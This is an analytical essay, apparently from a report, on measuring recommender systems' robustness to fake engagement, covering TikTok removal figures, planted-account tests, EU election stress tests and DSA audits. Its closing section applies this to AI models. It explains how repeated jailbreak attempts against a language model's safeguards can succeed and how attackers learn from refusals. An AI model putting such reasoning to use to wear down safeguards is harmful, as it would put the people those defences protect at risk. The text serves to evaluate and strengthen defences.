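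## Whether live deployment tests robustness

Recommenders have worked under attack for more than twenty years, but that record may not be a good test of their robustness, because some attacks can go undetected. Facebook could estimate how many abusive accounts its detectors had missed because specialists labelled random samples of all its accounts. Platforms more often publish only the number of fakes they caught.

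### What a test needs

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticised tests that look rigorous but don't reflect a real danger. They reviewed research on defending machine-learning models, mainly image classifiers. In nearly all of the papers, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers had to work that way and found none. They asked researchers to start from a realistic threat model and to state whether the attacker and defender take repeated turns.

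Applied to recommenders, this suggests that a test of robustness needs five things:

1. A threat model.
2. Attacks that the tester knows took place.
3. A measured outcome, preferably the reach that the attack gained among real users.
4. A known amount of effort by the attacker, in money, accounts or time.
5. A result, chosen beforehand, that would count as failure.

Live deployment exposes a recommender system to many attacks, but the platform knows only about those that somebody noticed. Live deployment also doesn't test against a single threat model, because different kinds of attackers are active at the same time. Spammers and intelligence services are counted in the same removal total, and spammers have far more accounts. If a platform catches 950,000 of a million spam accounts and none of 200 government-run accounts, its overall detection rate still rounds to 95%.

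Platforms do measure reach for some purposes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the share of Feed content that came from the 20 most widely viewed domains, about 0.3% in the last quarter of 2025. Reports on fake engagement mostly count accounts and likes rather than reach. Effort can be measured for commercial attacks, since vendors' prices show what they cost, but nobody outside a government knows how many people that government assigned to an operation.

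The fifth requirement is the hardest to meet with removal figures. TikTok (2025) reported in September that its removals of fake followers had returned to past trends, while its removals of fake likes had risen. It presented both as part of its continuing action against inauthentic behaviour. A fall can mean fewer fakes are arriving, and a rise can mean detection has improved, so neither result could have shown that TikTok's defences were failing.

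### Removals without a denominator

Suppose a platform removes one million fake accounts in three months. If there were 10 million, it caught 10% of them and left nine million. If there were 1.05 million, it caught about 95% and left 50,000. In general,

share caught = R / (R + U)

where R is the number removed and U is the number that the platform missed. It publishes R, but usually nobody knows U.

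*TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's American business removed 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June 2026 and blocked another 64.8 million spam accounts at registration. Of the fakes that got past registration, TikTok caught 94% if one million escaped, but only 49% if 15 million did. Fifteen million isn't absurd for a service with more than 200 million American users. It would be about 7% of them, and Facebook found that 3.8% of its own accounts were abusive even with its best detector running.

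Including blocked registrations would make both percentages look better, but the number of blocked registrations is a poor measure of success. A program that fails a thousand times before registering an account may add a thousand to the blocked total, even though its owner got the account they wanted.

Hutchinson notes that TikTok removed significantly more fake accounts than in the previous quarter, either because more spammers are targeting it or because its detection is improving. But users are better off only if fewer fake accounts remain. If the number of new fakes doubles and TikTok catches the same share, removals double, but so does the number it misses.

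The same report is more useful where it separates the fake follows TikTok prevented from those it removed later. In the United States, TikTok prevented 403.2 million fake follow requests and removed 781.4 million fake followers, so about 66% of the fake follows it knew of had counted for some time before removal. 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*, citing the company's press service, says that in the same quarter TikTok blocked more than 7.5 billion attempts to inflate follower counts worldwide and removed 2.7 billion followers. By those figures, about 26% were removed only after they had counted.

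The American figure looks much worse, but it may include a purge of old followers, and the two businesses may count differently. These ratios also leave out the fakes that TikTok never found. They still measure something that matters to an attacker, and TikTok could make them far more informative by publishing how long the removed followers lasted before removal.

The number of fake accounts TikTok removes worldwide varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It removed 77.0 million in the second quarter of 2025 (HapaKenya, *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement*, 2025), 118.6 million in the third (Lanka Business Online, *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*) and 147.7 million in the fourth (Arab News, *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, 2026). The total then fell by 42% to 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026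 (ARY News, *TikTok Releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, 2026).

Fewer attacks, weaker detection or better blocking at registration could explain the fall. It may also be partly due to a change in which accounts are counted. TikTok USDS Joint Venture took over the American service on 22 January 2026, according to a filing by the company, so later worldwide totals may leave out some or all American accounts.

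TikTok deserves some credit for publishing enough for readers to raise these questions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X's latest available report covered 2024, and that Meta reported how many fake accounts it removed from Facebook but not from Instagram.

### What "found proactively" means

TikTok also reports that it removed 99.5% of violating videos in the second quarter of 2026 before any user reported them, which its press service called a record. This percentage is easy to mistake for the share of bad videos that TikTok catches. Its denominator is the number of videos TikTok removed:

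proactive rate = videos removed before any user report ÷ all videos removed

Suppose users upload 1,000 videos that break the rules. The platform finds 199 by itself, removes one more after a complaint, and leaves 800 online. Its proactive rate is the share of removed videos that it found by itself. That rate would be 100% if users stopped complaining, and even with the complaint it is 99.5%, although the platform caught only a fifth of the videos that broke the rules.

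According to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*, TikTok removed 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos published that quarter. About 940,000 of those removals, the remaining 0.5%, followed a user's report. TikTok restored nearly seven times as many videos, 6.3 million, after successful appeals. The proactive rate doesn't reflect these mistaken removals either, and it covers every kind of violation, so it is weak evidence about fake engagement in particular.

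In its European reporting, TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions between July and December 2025 as correct, according to Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes latest EU usage, enforcement data*. This figure measures precision, which can be excellent even if a detector misses almost everything it should catch, because the detector may act only on the most obvious cases.

### Planting known fakes

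A tester who plants fake accounts knows how many there are. If the platform removes k of K planted accounts, the estimated share caught is k/K, and

estimated number of fakes = accounts removed × K / k

If the platform that removed one million accounts catches 100 of 1,000 planted accounts, it probably had about 10 million fakes. If it catches 950, it probably had about 1.05 million. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a later catch.

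The estimate is reliable only if the planted accounts resemble the accounts they are meant to represent. If the tester buys from the cheapest vendors, the result applies to cheap accounts. The estimate's precision also depends on how many vendors the tester used. If the platform removes 100 of 1,000 independent accounts, the true share caught is probably between 8% and 12%. But if the accounts came in equal numbers from ten vendors, and the platform identified one vendor and removed all of its accounts, the tester has observed only one success in ten. The true share of vendors caught could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

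NATO's researchers know which engagement is fake because they buy it themselves, so their removal rates are more informative than a platform's totals. In the 2025 round, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also tested registration by trying to create accounts automatically. Facebook and Bluesky suspended these accounts at once, Instagram and X required extra steps, and TikTok and YouTube did relatively little to stop them. A few months later, TikTok reported that it had prevented more than 352 million fake registrations worldwide in one quarter. TikTok may have improved in between, but a platform can block hundreds of millions of fake registrations and still let automated accounts register fairly easily.

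A platform could run better versions of these experiments than any outsider could. Its own red team could plant several kinds of accounts, from bulk likers to personas built up slowly, without telling the people who run the detectors. It could then measure how many real users saw the promoted posts, and how much money and work each extra thousand views required.

Bug bounties, which many software companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, could show how much it costs to manipulate a recommender system. Suppose a platform offers $5,000 to anyone who can use fake signals to put a harmless test video in front of 100,000 users who have agreed to take part. If skilled people try for a year and nobody succeeds, the attack probably costs more than $5,000. If somebody succeeds in a week, the platform has learned the method and its cost. The platform would first have to decide what counts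 as a flaw, which Twitter and the people who reported its reputation score could not agree on.

### What years of attack can show

Designed tests also have a serious weakness, because they cover only the attacks their designers think of. Real attackers try methods that a researcher would consider too crude or would never imagine, such as filling tweets with random dictionary words and deleting them minutes later. They keep whatever works, since their income depends on it. A platform with a billion users faces a wider variety of attacks than a red team could produce.

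Gilmer and colleagues considered email spam a good model for security research because spammers and the people building filters had been responding to each other, with money at stake on both sides, since long before the research on slightly altered images. One of their favourite examples is a spam filter designed to cope with deliberate misspellings. It wasn't perfect, but it dealt with a method spammers were actually using to get past filters.

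Repeated play also tests how quickly the defender recovers, which a single experiment usually leaves out. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, because the defender can collect examples and train on them. A recommender that recovers within a day of failing may be good enough, and only a live contest, with repeated attacks and retraining, shows whether the operator can manage that.

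Surviving live deployment can be strong evidence that a recommender system is robust, provided that failures would have been noticed. If a weak platform suffers a serious manipulation in half of all years, its chance of getting through ten years without one is about one in a thousand, so a clean ten-year record would nearly rule out such weakness. But if outsiders or staff notice only one serious manipulation in ten, the chance that the same platform's record looks clean rises to 60%, and the record is very weak evidence of robustness.

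Live deployment gives stronger evidence of failure than of robustness. Fake trends at the top of Twitter's trending list in Turkey proved that a few hundred accounts could manipulate it. If researchers had found no fake trends, they could not have told whether Twitter had stopped them or the operators had hidden them better.

### Attacks that nobody has needed

Attackers have no reason to use a clever method while a simple one works. To illustrate this, Gilmer and colleagues point to research on stop signs with subtle markings meant to confuse a self-driving car. Someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which takes less skill and works on every car.

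Even twenty years of attacks by one method are little evidence that a platform can withstand others. If cheap likes move a ranking, vendors will sell them, and the platform's defenses against poisoned training data will rarely be tested. When the platform finally blocks the likes, attackers will turn to the next cheapest method, and the defenses against that method may never have faced a serious attack.

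Rare, high-stakes attacks are even harder to learn about. Suppose a platform has been through 30 elections without a successful large manipulation. Even if any success would have been obvious, the chance of one could still be almost 10% per election, at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation also assumes that elections are similar, independent trials, but a government with a good method might save it for the election it cares about most. The 30 earlier elections would then provide no evidence about that method.

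An imperfect defence can still be useful despite these objections. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy malware detectors assuming that a determined attacker can fool them, because the detectors still catch known threats from less skilled attackers. The same may be true of recommender defences. A live record can support the claim that they handle ordinary commercial spam with tolerable downsides, but it may not show how they would perform against a patient attacker with a large budget.

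### Election exercises

Regulators have organised "stress tests" before several European elections. These exercises tested how people would communicate and did not involve attacks on the platforms' systems.

The German stress test took place on 31 January 2025, three weeks before the federal election. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for the Digital Services Act, ran it with the European Commission (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X took part, along with national authorities and civil society groups. The participants worked through several invented scenarios, tried out the platforms' reporting procedures and practised exchanging information. A Commission spokesperson said the idea was to check with platforms how they would react (Reuters, *Meta, TikTok and X to join EU stress test for German election*). The Commission had held a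 similar exercise in April 2024, before the European elections (European Commission, *German Digital Services Coordinator tests platforms’ readiness under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

The regulator's president said the same day that Germany was well prepared, and heise online's *Government considers itself "prepared" for social media election interference* reports that his agency drew a positive conclusion. The agency's announcement includes no response times, scores or examples of anything that went wrong.

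Romania held its exercise on 27 March 2025, before the rerun of its presidential election. ANCOM's *tabletop exercise to test the response capacity of platforms* (2025) describes how teams from the authorities, civil society, TikTok, Google, Meta and X discussed three hypothetical scenarios together. The Irish regulator, which supervises the European headquarters of many large platforms, also took part. Datta (2025) reported a day later in *Romania conducts social media "stress test" ahead of May election* that ANCOM had not explicitly said whether the platforms' reassurances were sufficient.

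ANCOM's *Annual Report of Romanian Digital Services Coordinator* (2026) says that the exercise identified good practices and some points that needed clarification, but doesn't list them. The Commission later told Romanian members of the European Parliament that it had let platforms test their own preparedness, according to Romania Insider.

Such exercises can be valuable, because an electoral official who discovers a fake network two days before a vote needs to know whom to call and what evidence the platform requires. But a scenario on paper can't show whether a recommender would promote a flood of fake comments, and nobody published a standard for judging whether a platform had passed.

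The organisers could have tested the reporting channels by placing a few hundred harmless fake accounts on each platform, reporting half of them through the new channel, and publishing how many of each half were gone after 24 hours. The reported half would measure the platform's response to officials, and the other half would measure its own detection.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they pose to elections. They publish an annual report on this, and independent auditors check their compliance.

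Quaritsch, in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, compared platforms' claims about the Romanian, German and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 with what outsiders observed. The platforms said they had effective measures against most of the risks they identified. Journalists and civil society groups repeatedly found failures, such as accounts impersonating Polish candidates. It is unclear whether these failures broke the law, because neither the Digital Services Act nor the European Commission's guidelines define in practical terms how well a measure has to work.

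An auditor can confirm that a platform has a team for fake accounts and that the team follows its procedures, but judging whether the measures work requires a number to compare with a standard. A regulator could, for example, require that €1,000 of purchased engagement increase a post's real audience by no more than 5%, and have the auditor buy the engagement. Platforms would object, with some reason, that they might concentrate on passing that one test. The auditor could change the vendors and the kind of engagement each year without telling the platforms.

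Quaritsch also observes that platforms answer questions about biased recommendations mainly by describing their defences against fake engagement. A candidate may get far more reach than a rival without any fake engagement, and a test for manipulation would miss this. When people suspected X of favouring a party before the German election, the Commission asked for internal documents about the recommender and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents about later changes until the end of 2025, as Democracy Reporting International describes. Investigators could learn much more about a ranking from such records than from a tabletop exercise, although the concern here was about the company rather than outside attackers.

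Researchers could in principle fill some of the gaps, because the Act's detailed rules have let approved researchers apply for data that platforms don't publish since October 2025. ANCOM received no applications for its initial assessment in 2025, though the rules had applied for only a few weeks. According to Quaritsch, X has continued to refuse researchers' requests for election data despite losing in court and being fined €40 million. Germany's Digital Services Coordinator wrote in its report for 2025 that the Act's implementation was still at an early stage. The Commission's case against TikTok could eventually provide a benchmark if the decision explains what an effective defence would have been.

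### What carries over to AI models

Developers of AI models also use red-teaming and adversarial training, for example to stop a model from helping with a crime.

Much the same denominator problem applies here. A developer who announces that its filters blocked a million harmful requests has published R, the number caught, but not U, the number missed. It could plant known harmful requests in its live traffic and count how many get through, much as a platform could plant fake accounts. It would also need to report how much effort a successful attack takes. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits to test a program that recognised them. They typically needed only six attempts to cause an error, and a defender learns more from that number than from knowing only that the attack can work.

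The digit program also illustrates a risk of adversarial training. Its designers had trained it to withstand small changes to each pixel, and it had survived many researchers' attempts to defeat it within those limits. Gilmer and colleagues then altered the background as much as they liked while leaving the digit readable, and the program failed every time. Its good record had depended on attackers staying within the limits it was trained on. Gilmer and colleagues also report that other researchers showed 18 published defences to be weaker than claimed by designing new attacks specifically for them.

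One suggestion is to keep some families of attack out of training and use them only for testing. This would help with both recommenders and language models. TikTok cleaned up only the posts that NATO's researchers had shown it, so the remaining posts served as this kind of test. A developer who trains a model on a red team's successful requests should likewise test it on requests that the team never disclosed.

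A single failure can do much more harm in a language model than in a recommender system, though. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts. A vendor who sends 10,000 fake likes gets 100 through, which hardly matters to a popular video. But someone seeking a dangerous answer from a language model may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from refusals and a developer may close the account after the first few attempts. Still, a defence that stops enough fake engagement to put a vendor out of business could be far too weak for a model that can do serious harm.

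Attackers also get clearer feedback from a language model than from a recommender system. A vendor has to infer from noisy view counts whether a platform is ignoring its likes, while a person who asks a model for something sees the answer at once. Defenders, however, have a harder time detecting misuse of a language model. A manipulated video has to appear in many people's feeds to be of any use, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it, whereas a person who obtains dangerous instructions can keep them private. The developer may have a record of the conversation, but somebody has to recognise it as harmful, and the developer has no record if the person runs the model on their own computer.

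A period without incidents after a model's release is weaker evidence of robustness than a similar period on a social network. Spammers attack recommenders every day, so a platform quickly collects examples of ordinary attacks. Far fewer people want to use a model to cause a catastrophe, and months may pass before one of them tries. Developers also replace their models often, and a new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked.

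A platform can usually undo a bad ranking by discounting the fake likes and recalculating the order, although it can't take back what people have already seen. If somebody tricks an AI system that controls a bank account or a company's files, the money may be gone or the files deleted before anyone notices. Gilmer and colleagues recommend also considering defences outside the model, such as having a voice assistant notify its owner whenever it receives a command. Requiring a person's approval before an AI system makes a payment is a similar defence, and it can prevent the loss even when the model has been fooled.
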